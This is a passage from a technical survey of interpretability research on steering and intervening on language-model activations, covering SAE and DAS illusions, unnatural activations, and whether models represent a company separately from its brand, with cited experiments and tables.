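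SAE features show a similar gap between prediction and steering. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), the features with the largest coefficients for predicting a model's answers had steering effects about a hundred times smaller than those coefficients. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that the features with the highest statistical scores are not the best to steer. Features whose directions resemble a probe's were often about as effective, which suggests steering with several features when an SAE has split a concept among them.

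Choosing better output features might therefore have made steering more selective in the four-concept experiment too. Mueller and colleagues tested this by replacing their selection rule. They scored each feature by its activation multiplied by its gradient, which is the rate at which the final-layer probe's output for the target concept changes with the feature. They steered the feature with the highest average score.

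The effects on log-odds became much larger, but selectivity and independence fell slightly. Gradient selection favours features with a large effect on the target, regardless of their effects on other concepts. The distinction between detecting and controlling can explain weak steering, but not why steering with a strong feature also changes other concepts.

### Training on differences between texts

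Other researchers have tried to learn better features by changing the training data or the objective. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, introduced the SSAE used in the experiment above. It takes two texts, such as "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame", and subtracts one activation from the other. The shape and the object cancel out, leaving three changes to explain. If δ is the difference, r the encoder and q the decoder, training minimises

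E‖δ − q(r(δ))‖² subject to E‖r(δ)‖₁ ≤ β

The constraint makes the SSAE account for each difference with few changes. Nobody has to label the concepts or find pairs that differ in only one of them.

Joshi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an ideal version of this method recovers each concept that varies within pairs, up to order and scale. The model must represent concepts linearly, the directions for the varying concepts must be linearly independent, and the amount of change must vary continuously. The pairs must also be diverse enough that, for every concept, the pairs in which it stays the same include changes in each of the others. For a company and its brand, some pairs must change the brand but keep the company, as with Nike and Converse, and others must change the company but keep the brand, as with texts about Converse from before and after Nike bought it. Country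 and continent rarely meet this condition, because changing the continent means changing the country.

The table gives MCC scores for Gemma 2 2B.

| Data | SSAE | Public SAE | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English and French words | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Two correlated concepts | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| Truthfulness | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

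The SSAE's advantage was largest on word pairs with two correlated concepts. It was small on the more realistic texts used for truthfulness and refusal.

To test steering, Joshi and colleagues compared the SSAE's directions with the actual change in activation between texts that differed in one concept. The match was generally closer when the MCC was higher. But when they gave the SSAE more features than there were concepts, the MCC fell substantially while steering accuracy rose. In another test, they steered towards female gender, and female pronouns appeared at a lower steering strength with the SSAE than with the public SAE. This test counted pronouns, so it measured control over gender but not whether steering changed anything else.

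The four-concept experiment provides that missing check. The SSAE had lower average selectivity than the top-k SAE in all four comparisons, even though the SSAE's theory guarantees that it separates concepts when the theory's assumptions hold.

### Concepts that separate two behaviours

*Causal Differentiating Concepts* (Goyal, Daumé and colleagues, 2025) starts from the model's behaviour. In its example, a model predicts from a biography whether the person earns a six-figure salary. The prediction is usually yes for lawyers and no for painters. For accountants, who fall in between, it depends on gender. Sorting the answers by probability gives four groups of biographies. Moving a biography from the highest group to the lowest requires changing the person's occupation, while moving it between the two middle groups requires changing their gender.

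A concept differentiates two groups if changing it is necessary to move a text from one to the other, and for some texts also sufficient. Goyal and colleagues assume that every concept does this, on its own, for at least one pair of groups. They also assume that the log-probability of each behaviour depends linearly on the concepts, up to a constant shared by all behaviours. They then train a small set of features to predict the groups, with an extra loss

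min over pairs of ‖z_l − z_k − δ_kl‖²

where z_k and z_l are the features of texts from groups k and l, and only one entry of δ_kl can differ from zero. The loss is small if at least some texts in the two groups differ in a single feature. Under the two assumptions, the method provably recovers the concepts up to order and scale.

The researchers tested the method on real biographies with simulated income judgements. With activations from Llama 3.1 8B, adding the extra loss raised disentanglement from 0.05 to 0.86 and the MCC from 0.54 to 0.81. Public SAEs reached at most 0.76 on disentanglement, even when the researchers used the true labels to choose the best feature for gender and for occupation. In a second study, they grouped prompts by how likely Llama was to refuse them. The method found two features, which they interpret as harmfulness and topic.

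These results are all about detection. Goyal and colleagues leave steering to future work. In the biography test, a formula produced the judgements, so the features did not have to match anything Llama itself used to make a decision.

### Capacity, responsiveness and alignment

A direction that controls a concept in one text may fail to do so in another. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain this by splitting the effect of a small push into three factors. Let v be the push, and let J describe how the model's scores for the next token respond to small changes in the activation. Let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The change in the total probability of the concept's tokens is approximately

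σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

with the standard deviations σ and the correlation weighted by the model's current token probabilities.

The first factor, capacity, measures how much the push changes the output overall. Typically, about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1 percent of the dimensions, account for most of the model's sensitivity at a given point. The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current probability of the concept's tokens. It is 0.5 when q is one half but 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand, so a push has little effect on a concept that the context makes very unlikely. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

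Shafran and Geva tested 50 concepts in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent, when the other two factors were high. When alignment was low, steering could make the concept less likely. The best direction for a concept also varied between contexts. In most of the models, the best directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2.

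They used this analysis to build causal probes, linear probes restricted to 128 high-capacity directions. Median steering scores rose by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model, while median detection accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. Ordinary probes were evidently using some directions that help detect a concept but have little influence on the output.

The formula also suggests why steering can become more effective without becoming more selective. When the target is the company and the second concept is the brand, r differs between them but σ(Jv) is the same. Higher capacity alone would therefore strengthen the effect on both concepts in the same proportion. To change the company concept without changing the brand, the push has to be aligned with the company's tokens and uncorrelated with the brand's. Shafran and Geva scored the target concept and the fluency of the text,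 so their results don't show whether causal probes are any more selective.

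## Does a successful intervention show that the model itself uses that representation?

Suppose a researcher takes a feature from the model's activation for Tokyo and swaps it into the activation for Paris. The model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. This shows that swapping the feature changes the country without changing the language. It doesn't show that the model uses the feature when nobody intervenes. The swap combines parts of two activations into one that may never occur with real text, and later layers may respond to it in ways they otherwise never would.

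### A swap through a direction that the input never moves

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a swap can succeed by combining two unrelated directions. A disconnected direction has different values on the base and source inputs, but nothing later in the model depends on it. A dormant direction has the same value on both inputs, but changing it would change the output. Swapping along either direction alone doesn't change the output. Swapping along a direction halfway between them does, because it transfers part of the difference along the disconnected direction to the dormant one.

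Their example is a network that copies a number x. Its three neurons have the values (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second neuron plus the third. The first neuron is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the number. With a base of 1 and a source of 5, the swaps have these results:

| Direction swapped | Neurons after the swap | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
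| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Halfway between the first and second | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last swap produces exactly the source's output by setting the second neuron to 2, a value that neuron never otherwise has. The swap does not change the third neuron, the only one that carries the number to the output on real inputs.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small. They used the indirect object identification task. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, then repeats one name by describing John handing something over, and stops just before the recipient. The model should answer "Mary". According to earlier research, attention in layers 7 and 8 records whether the repeated name came first or second, and attention in layers 9 to 11 uses that record to copy the other name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between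 the two and seemed to contribute little. It compresses 3,072 hidden numbers to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation are disconnected, meaning they cannot affect the block's output.

They trained one DAS direction for name position in this MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the difference in logits (the model's scores before they become probabilities) between the right name and the other name. At 100 percent the two names score equally on average, and above that the other name tends to score higher, which is the intended result.

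| What the swap copies | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the researchers removed its disconnected part, and copying the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the preference for the right name. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. Every part of the residual stream is read by some later component, so for the first check there, the researchers removed the part that the name-copying attention ignores. Makelov and colleagues conclude that DAS can find both directions the model uses and illusory ones. They recommend training DAS in the residual stream and checking a direction's role by more than its effect on the output.

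High RAVEL scores would not rule out this kind of illusion. If a dormant direction affects only answers about countries, swapping the activation along it can change "France" to "Japan" without changing "French", and so score perfectly on both Cause and Isolation.

The same phenomenon may explain why ROME, which edits a fact by altering an MLP block's weights, can change the fact in layers that don't seem to store it. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found MLP directions that made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but only when the directions kept their disconnected parts. They also showed that in many middle layers a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention on a single direction.

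### Whether to call these effects illusions

The developers of DAS disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024), arguing that removing the disconnected part also makes good directions fail. In the three-neuron network, the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into (0, −0.4, 0.8), which the output ignores, and (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along only the second part keeps 20 percent of the effect, so the output is 1.8 instead of 5.

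This counterexample depends on the length of the remaining part, which Makelov and colleagues rescale to length 1 before swapping. In this network, rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues expect it to make the loss worse. The neurons become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. The halfway direction also passes the test, because it leaves the same part after rescaling. The test therefore can't distinguish the good direction from the illusory one here. The comparison with copying the whole MLP activation in GPT-2 doesn't have this problem.

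Wu and colleagues also consider the experimental evidence weak. The MLP direction made GPT-2 switch names in only 4.2 percent of cases, although the model solves the task 91.6 percent of the time, and they take this as a failure to find anything. They point out that a logit score can be large even when no answer changes. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5 to 50.25 percent, the preference for it has halved, but it is still the more likely answer. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently removes nearly half of the preference matters even if it can't switch the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiments is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may only return the source's answer.

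If better evidence confirmed such effects, Wu and colleagues would regard them as "latent causal structure" and therefore worth discovering. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP block might contain two meaningful subspaces whose effects normally cancel, but they find this unlikely because every MLP block between two communicating parts of a model would probably need such a pair. They also acknowledge that rotating the coordinates of the three-neuron network gives the halfway direction the role of the third neuron, so their argument depends on components such as MLP blocks being meaningful units.

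Both groups measured almost the same effects. They could easily change the name position in the residual stream, but hardly at all in the MLP block. They disagree about whether an explanation of the network should include things it could do but normally doesn't. Even on Wu and colleagues' reading, the MLP direction is not evidence that the model uses that block to track name position.

### A flexible enough map fits almost any algorithm

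DAS looks for variables by rotating an activation. The theory behind it, causal abstraction, allows any invertible map. An algorithm describes a network if some map turns its activations into separate variables, and swapping those variables has the effects that the algorithm predicts. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction on the map, any algorithm for a task describes any network that meets five conditions:

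- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough parts, in the right order, to match the steps of the algorithm.
- The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an activation identifies its input, so a complicated enough map can compute any variable from it. The third ensures that the map can always return an activation that leads to the required answer. For example, a map could contain a lookup table from the activations of Paris and Tokyo to their countries, even if the model had no separate representation of countries.

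Sutter and colleagues tested how easily training finds such maps. They used a reversible neural network as the map and tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect object task, with one variable for the order of the names. With random weights, models of every size reached 100 percent agreement with the algorithm, although these models can't do the task. An eight-layer map fitted the largest model almost perfectly at every stage of training, even though the model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. A rotation came close to that fit only at the end of training, and its accuracy roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task.

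A flexible map can also obscure where a network represents something. In a small network that checks whether two pairs of objects are both equal or both unequal, rotations found the equality variables much less reliably in the third layer than in earlier ones, while the non-linear map found them almost perfectly in every layer. But all the maps stayed near 50 percent for an algorithm that copies the first object, so training may not find a map even when the theorem guarantees that one exists.

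One way to make the test informative again is to allow only rotations, if there is reason to think the model encodes the concept linearly. Sutter and colleagues have no general argument for this restriction, and even rotations sometimes scored above the model's own accuracy. Another way is to test on new entities, since the non-linear map did badly when none of the test names had occurred in training. RAVEL's test on unseen cities guards against memorisation in the same way. A model with random weights would be a useful further control for the non-linear versions of DAS that scored so well on MIB.

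### When part of an activation does more than the whole

Rotations have a separate problem that testing on new entities does not solve. Tanyel and Ayvaz (November 2026) compare a learned swap with whole-state patching at the same site. Whole-state patching involves no training and copies everything the network computed there, so its effect comes from the network. Learned swaps often have a larger effect, even though they replace only part of the activation.

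They measure effects on z, the log-odds of the source's answer over the base's answer. Let Δ = h_source − h_base, and let w be the gradient of z, which describes how z responds to small changes in the activation. To first order, which means treating z as a linear function of the activation, whole-state patching changes z by w · Δ. Swapping along a direction d of length 1 moves the activation by (d · Δ)d, so it changes z by

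e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ)

For a full set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, d_n, these effects add up to the effect of the whole:

e(d₁) + … + e(d_n) = w · Δ

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others together move the output back. Let θ be the angle between w and Δ, and let d lie at an angle φ from Δ on the way to w. Then e(d) = |w||Δ| cos φ cos(θ − φ). This is largest when d is halfway between w and Δ, where it equals

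½(w · Δ + |w||Δ|)

The maximum is greater than w · Δ unless w and Δ point the same way.

In their example, the two inputs' activations differ by Δ = (1, 0), and the gradient is w = (1, 1). Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does swapping along Δ. Swapping along the direction halfway between w and Δ, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.207. This swap moves the activation by (0.85, 0.35), which raises the second coordinate even though the two inputs have the same value there. Swapping along the perpendicular direction has an effect of −0.207. The larger effect doesn't mean that the halfway direction isolates the concept better. If the gradient is (0, 1) instead, patching the whole state has no effect, but swapping along the new halfway direction has an effect of 0.5, as in the illusion of Makelov and colleagues.

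The formula also explains why training on country questions alone overshot Tokyo's country reading in the earlier Paris and Tokyo example. In the three-neuron network, the best direction has 2.08 times the effect of the whole, so swapping along it from 5 into 1 would give an output of 9.3.

Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks and fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, whole-state patching has exactly the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS trained with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and its median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times as large, depending on the model. When they trained the same kind of swap with a squared-error loss to match the effect of whole-state patching, its effect came within a median of 3 percent of that target. The excess therefore comes mainly from the training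 objective.

The angle between w and the average change in activation also predicted how large an effect a single direction could have. On tasks with only two possible answers, the median angle was about 80 degrees, and the predicted maximum was typically within 2 to 6 percent of the measured one. (These figures leave out Gemma 2, which limits its output scores in a way that makes the approximation less accurate.)

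The excess persisted on new examples from RAVEL's test prompts, where DAS had a larger effect than the whole state in 223 of the 224 cases in which a single direction clearly could. Testing on unseen cities can expose a direction that works only for the training cities, but it can't expose an exaggerated effect that all cities share.

They compared the two kinds of swap in six smaller models at 18,221 sites, where a site is one layer and one region of the sentence for one task. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. At 4,300 sites, DAS changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, alone or in combination with another region of the sentence. Most of these DAS effects were small, with a median of 4 percent of the effect of replacing the input.

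Attention accounted for more than half of the excess inside the models. A learned direction can make a later layer attend to a token that would otherwise get little attention. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged film reviews such as "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10, whole-state patching had 9 percent of the effect of replacing the input, and DAS had 86 percent. When the researchers held attention at its values on the base input, the effect of DAS also fell to 9 percent.

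### Re-examining CausalGym

The CausalGym benchmark ranks methods by how far their swaps change a model's log-odds on 29 grammatical tasks. DAS scores highest, with a median of 2.1 to 3.1 times the score of whole-state patching, depending on model size. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the released code mistakenly exchanged the token positions of the base and the source, which mattered for 19 tasks. On the other ten, DAS beat whole-state patching in all 90 combinations of task and model size, while the other methods did so in 76 of 600.

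After they corrected the code, simple probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching on the 19 affected tasks, but DAS still beat it on every one. To check whether DAS led because it found better sites, they compared it with whole-state patching at the sites where DAS worked best, and in six models its entire lead remained. CausalGym's own control subtracts a method's score on arbitrary labels. With this control, the median advantage of DAS disappeared at all but the two smallest of nine model sizes. The ranking therefore only weakly supports the claim that DAS locates concepts best, though it is good evidence that DAS changes the output most.

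Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a check in three steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same site. Inside the model, also measure what the site adds when another region of the same layer is swapped with it, and use the larger effect.
2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the direction that training chose, and don't count it as stronger evidence about the site.
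3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the model uses the site.

They also recommend repeating the learned swap with attention frozen. At a site inside the model, the check takes at most five runs with a swap per pair of texts.

The check measures the size of an effect, so it can't establish that a direction is the right one. In the three-neuron network, the halfway direction would pass the check because it has exactly the same effect as the whole state. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues validated has a ratio of 140.7 to 123.6, or 1.14, although there is good evidence that GPT-2 uses it. The reference can also be too low when a model spreads a concept over three or more regions of a sentence.

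### Activations that the model never produces

Even a swap of the right size can put the model in an unnatural state. Suppose the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues prove that with enough pairs this happens for nearly every shape, except a box whose sides line up with the coordinate axes. They also observed unnatural activations when intervening with DAS, sparse autoencoders and differences of means.

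Such a departure is harmless for many purposes if the later layers ignore it. It is misleading if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on real inputs. Grant and colleagues give a small example with this unit:

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Inputs of class A have activations (1, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 1, 1, 0), and inputs of class B have (0, 0, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit is zero for all four. Adding the difference between the class means, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit rises to 0.5. The network then outputs A, although the two units that normally detect A remain at zero.

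An unnatural activation may also seem harmless on some prompts but change the answer on others. For example, swapping a city's country could leave the model's answer about the city's language unchanged on every test prompt but change it on other prompts, so how much a high Isolation score shows depends on how varied the test prompts are.

Grant and colleagues tried to keep swaps more natural by adding a loss that pulls the swapped activation towards the average of real activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small amount of this loss made the activations more natural without reducing accuracy. In a small artificial network, training with a version of this loss alone reduced the distance between natural and swapped activations from 0.032 to 0.007, and the features transferred better to new classes. Grant and colleagues warn that more natural activations can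 still trigger hidden pathways.

This remedy doesn't always suit linked concepts. If a swap gives Paris Tokyo's country but keeps its language as French, the target would be an average over French-speaking cities in Japan, and there are none. RAVEL requires such combinations, so even a perfect swap may create an activation unlike any real city's. For the combination of Canada and French, Montreal could supply a target because it is a French-speaking city in Canada.

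An activation's distance from natural ones may not reveal whether an intervention worked through a hidden pathway. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful swaps depended on them. On a task about "he" and "she", distance to the nearest natural activation detected those swaps with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46, where 0.5 is chance, because they tended to be closer to natural activations than the other swaps were.

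DAS also tended to use these pathways. When Liu and Chen trained it on the altered models, pathways that pushed individual neurons outside their usual range supplied most of the effect in 81 to 100 percent of its successes on the pronoun task. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers reduced that share from nearly all successes to under 5 percent.

They propose a test that holds each MLP neuron in those later layers within the range it has on real inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the swap's effect disappears. The test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 1.00 for pathways that pushed neurons out of range, but was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual.

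In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful swaps relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did on a subject–verb agreement task, but only when the researchers prevented DAS from using the main directions of variation and the direction it would normally find. Such hidden pathways therefore seem rare in ordinary use. But the test covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it could miss many of the effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz traced to attention.

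### Effect sizes and RAVEL scores

RAVEL's Cause score counts correct answers, so it may not show when swapping a trained direction has a larger effect than copying the whole activation. Suppose copying the whole Tokyo activation gives "Japan" log-odds of 2 over "France", and swapping a trained direction gives log-odds of 6. Both count as one correct answer. Tanyel and Ayvaz found such an excess just before the output in 1,103 cases, but DAS was significantly more accurate than copying the whole activation in only 555 of them. In 317 cases both were perfectly accurate, so accuracy could not have shown any difference.

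Whole-state patching copies every attribute at once, so it fails the Isolation test by design and can't serve as a standard for separation. Its low Disentangle score in RAVEL reflects this design and isn't a reason to avoid using it as a reference for the size of an effect.

For a country feature, a researcher could report the change in log-odds on both country and language questions, next to the changes from whole-state patching. If whole-state patching moves the country answer by 4 and the language answer by 3, a feature that moves them by 4 and 0.3 has the same effect as whole-state patching on the country and a tenth of its effect on the language. A feature that moves them by 10 and 0.3 could have the same Cause and Isolation scores, but the extra 6 would come from the learned direction. If whole-state patching didn't move the country answer at all, neither feature would be evidence that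 the model uses the country there. This might happen in a late layer, where the model no longer uses the city's name.

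## When an entity and its brand are both candidates, which one caused the output?

A company and its brand are harder to separate than a city's country and language. A researcher can ask about a city's country or language alone, and thousands of cities supply different combinations of the two. But a company and its brand usually share a name, appear in the same texts and have most of their facts in common. A model that recommends Nike running shoes might rely on what it has learned about the company, such as its size, or about the brand, such as its slogans and athletes, and it would output "Nike" either way.

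Some facts could belong to either the company or its brand. *LLM Unbranding* (Ożóg, Wojciechowska and colleagues, 2026) counts founders among the cues that identify a brand, along with slogans, logos and products, although a founder such as Phil Knight seems to belong with the company.

Deleting the name doesn't isolate either concept, partly because other details can still identify the entity. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026), a project that strips names from training text, notes that a description such as "the 44th President" still picks out one person. For financial texts, the instructions in *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025) tell a model to remove products, people, places, dates and all numbers as well as the firm's name. A second, more aggressive prompt handles texts that still gave the firm away. In *The Popular Get More Popular*, Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026) replaced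 every name on a set of product pages, and language models still guessed the brand correctly 38 percent of the time.

### Activations: swapping Nike for Tesla

Birardi and Paulo came closest to testing this pair at the activation level. For each of 12 products, they asked Gemma 2 2B who founded the company that makes it. They found features with a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the sparse autoencoder and approximates the model's MLP blocks. They then ran short test prompts and grouped the features by the words that activated them, which gave each product a set of product, company and founder features.

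One experiment swapped Nike for Tesla by suppressing Nike's company and founder features and amplifying Tesla's. "Elon" became the most likely next token, with a probability of 0.82, and the continuation also mentioned Tesla. Because the swap changes both the company and founder features by design, it can't show which of them produced the answer.

Results for separate groups of features are more informative. The table shows how often the new founder's name appeared across all 132 ordered pairs of products at a fixed steering strength.

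| Features swapped | New founder named |
|---|---|
| Product | 0.8% |
| Company | 9.1% |
| Founder | 16.7% |
| Product and company | 2.3% |
| Product and founder | 3.8% |
| Company and founder | 34.1% |
| All three | 23.5% |

Company and founder features used together had a success rate above 25.8 percent, the sum of their separate rates. When Birardi and Paulo chose the best combination and strength for each pair, the success rate rose to 41.7 percent, compared with 7.6 percent for random features matched in number and layer. The labelled features therefore do affect the answer. But some founder features may only promote the founder's name, in which case their effect is weak evidence of how the model represents the company.

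The labels are also ambiguous. Each group is named after the token on which its features are most active, so a group labelled "Nike" could represent the company, the brand or only the word. In a swap from Windows to Oculus that used only company features, the model gave "Rift", an Oculus product, a probability of about 55 percent, while the probability of the founder's first name, "Palmer", stayed near zero. Birardi and Paulo suggest that these "company" features encode the product. They selected such cases because they were extreme, and they treat their explanations as hypotheses.

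No swap was tested with a question about the brand alone, such as what its slogan is. The experiment is therefore evidence that these features help determine which founder Gemma names, but not that Gemma represents the company and the brand separately. A brief literature search found no other study that intervenes on activations to distinguish a company from its brand. The remaining evidence about this pair comes from behavioural studies, in which researchers changed a model's input text, instructions or weights and recorded its answers.

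### Behaviour: telling a model which product it is

A language model is a product of a company with a chief executive. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) tests whether a preference for the model, the company or the chief executive extends to the other two. The researchers gave a model two names and a list of positive and negative words, and asked it to write one of the names after each word. When GPT-4o wasn't told its identity, it showed no preference between "GPT" and its rivals' names. The researchers then added a line to the system prompt that told the model either its true identity or that it was the competing model. They ran 240 queries per condition.

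The table shows the percentage of words that fitted a preference for the first name in each pair, where 50 percent means no preference.

| Model | Names compared | Told its true identity | Told it is the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Google | 98 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI over Anthropic | 91 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over OpenAI | 85 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google over Anthropic | 74 | 13 |
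| GPT-4o | Altman over Pichai | 38 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | Altman over Amodei | 80 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Altman | 96 | 95 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Pichai over Amodei | 97 | 96 |

Changing the identity assigned to a model moved its preferences between companies by 41 to 88 points, but its preferences between chief executives by only 1 to 29. Lehr and colleagues attribute the difference to the executives' existing reputations, since both models favoured Sundar Pichai of Google whichever identity they were assigned. A model's expressed attitudes to a company and to its leader can therefore respond differently to the same change.

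In one control, the line "You are not ChatGPT" did not produce the same preference, so mentioning the name is not enough to cause it. In another, the researchers invented a model, Kingo, and a company that had supposedly trained it, Ramp AI. Models told that they were Kingo strongly preferred Ramp AI, although they could not have learned anything about the company in training.

These results show that a preference can extend from a product to its maker. They don't show whether the product or the company matters more, because no condition changed the company while keeping the product the same. Such a condition could have told GPT-4o that it was still ChatGPT but that Google now owned it.

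If models favoured the company itself, they should also favour its other products. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked 102 models about 42 product categories. Anthropic's models recommended Claude as an AI assistant in 92 percent of their answers, compared with 15 percent for other labs' models. But Google's models recommended Google Search and the Chrome browser less often than other labs' models did. This fits a preference for the assistant better than a general preference for the company, although recommending a browser is a very different task from sorting words.

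Parikh also found that the wording of the question affects which brand appears. The most common answer was Nike when models were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks when they were asked to recommend one and then pick. The most common answer differed between the two wordings in 26 of the 42 categories. A feature that makes a model output "Nike" when asked to name a brand may therefore have little effect on its recommendations.

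### Behaviour: changing or removing the brand's name

Monaco and colleagues came closer to varying one concept at a time. They gave four models 24 shopping questions, each with five product pages to rank. On one of the five pages, they changed only the names.

The page had an average rank of 3.21 (1 is best) with its real brand and product names and 3.65 with invented ones, a drop of 0.44 places. Inventing only the product name lowered the rank by 0.14 places, so the brand name accounted for the other 0.30. Rewriting the page to be more persuasive or better organised, with the same facts, improved the rank by only about 0.02 places.

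Whether a brand was real affected its ranking more than how well known it was. With the same invented product name, a little-known real brand ranked 0.19 places above an invented one, while a well-known brand had no significant advantage over a little-known one. This comparison separates the effect of the brand name from that of the product name, but not from that of the company, because a new brand name also implies a new company.

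Ożóg and colleagues tried to stop models from identifying a brand at all. Their benchmark covers 20 brands, including Nike, Apple and Coca-Cola, with 5,378 core prompts and several supplementary sets. They measured two kinds of leakage in the answers, naming the brand and including its "trade dress", meaning a slogan, product, logo, founder or other identifying cue. For example, a red label and a contoured bottle identify Coca-Cola without naming it.

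They compared a fixed instruction not to mention the brand with four methods that retrain the model to forget it. They also introduced a method of their own, MUTE, which searches for a better instruction. MUTE generates up to 24 candidate system prompts, tests them, rewrites the best five and repeats this for three more rounds. Its score for a prompt is

F = 2(1 − L)R / ((1 − L) + R)

where L is the share of answers that leak the brand and R is the share of unrelated questions that the model still answers correctly. A prompt that makes the model refuse everything has an R near zero and so a low score.

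The table gives averages over the four models tested. All figures are percentages except quality, which a language model rated from 1 to 5.

| Method | Names the brand | Trade dress | Names any brand | Retained knowledge | World facts | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53 | 39 | 75 | 100 | 59 | 4.7 |
| Fixed instruction | 14 | 21 | 28 | 100 | 57 | 4.6 |
| SimNPO | 39 | 28 | 75 | 99 | 57 | 4.5 |
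| NPO | 45 | 34 | 74 | 99 | 61 | 4.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 52 | 42 | 71 | 96 | 59 | 4.5 |
| Gradient difference | 45 | 34 | 73 | 99 | 59 | 4.7 |
| MUTE | 6 | 14 | 15 | 100 | 55 | 4.5 |

The fixed instruction removed about three-quarters of the direct mentions but less than half of the trade dress. The gap was wider on Llama 3.1 8B, where direct mentions fell from 50 to 3 percent but trade dress fell only from 37 to 22 percent. MUTE reduced both further on average, but on Mistral 7B it left slightly more trade dress than the fixed instruction did (21.5 versus 20.2 percent), and accuracy on world facts fell from 64 to 51 percent.

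The benchmark separates a brand's name from its other cues, but it treats the company and the brand as one target. An answer that mentions a founder counts as a leak, and the tests of retained knowledge cover general topics rather than facts about the company. A method that erased the company and the brand together could therefore get a perfect score. MUTE leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the activations may still represent both even when neither appears in the answer.

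### Dividing the credit between two causes

Suppose a researcher can add a cue about the company, a cue about the brand, or both to a prompt. In an invented experiment, a model recommends the company's shoes 10 percent of the time with neither cue, 40 percent with only the company cue, 40 percent with only the brand cue, and 45 percent with both.

One way to measure the company's contribution is to average the effect of adding its cue before and after the brand cue. Adding it first raises the rate from 10 to 40 percent, or 30 points. Adding it second raises the rate from 40 to 45 percent, or 5 points. The average, called the Shapley value in game theory, is 17.5 points. The brand's average is also 17.5 points, and together they account for the full rise of 35.

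It divides the credit evenly, but it hides how the two cues work together. Very different experiments can produce the same average:

| Relationship | Neither | Company only | Brand only | Both | Company added first | Company added second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue nearly suffices | 10 | 40 | 40 | 45 | 30 | 5 | 17.5 |
| Effects add up | 10 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 45 | 17.5 | 17.5 | 17.5 |
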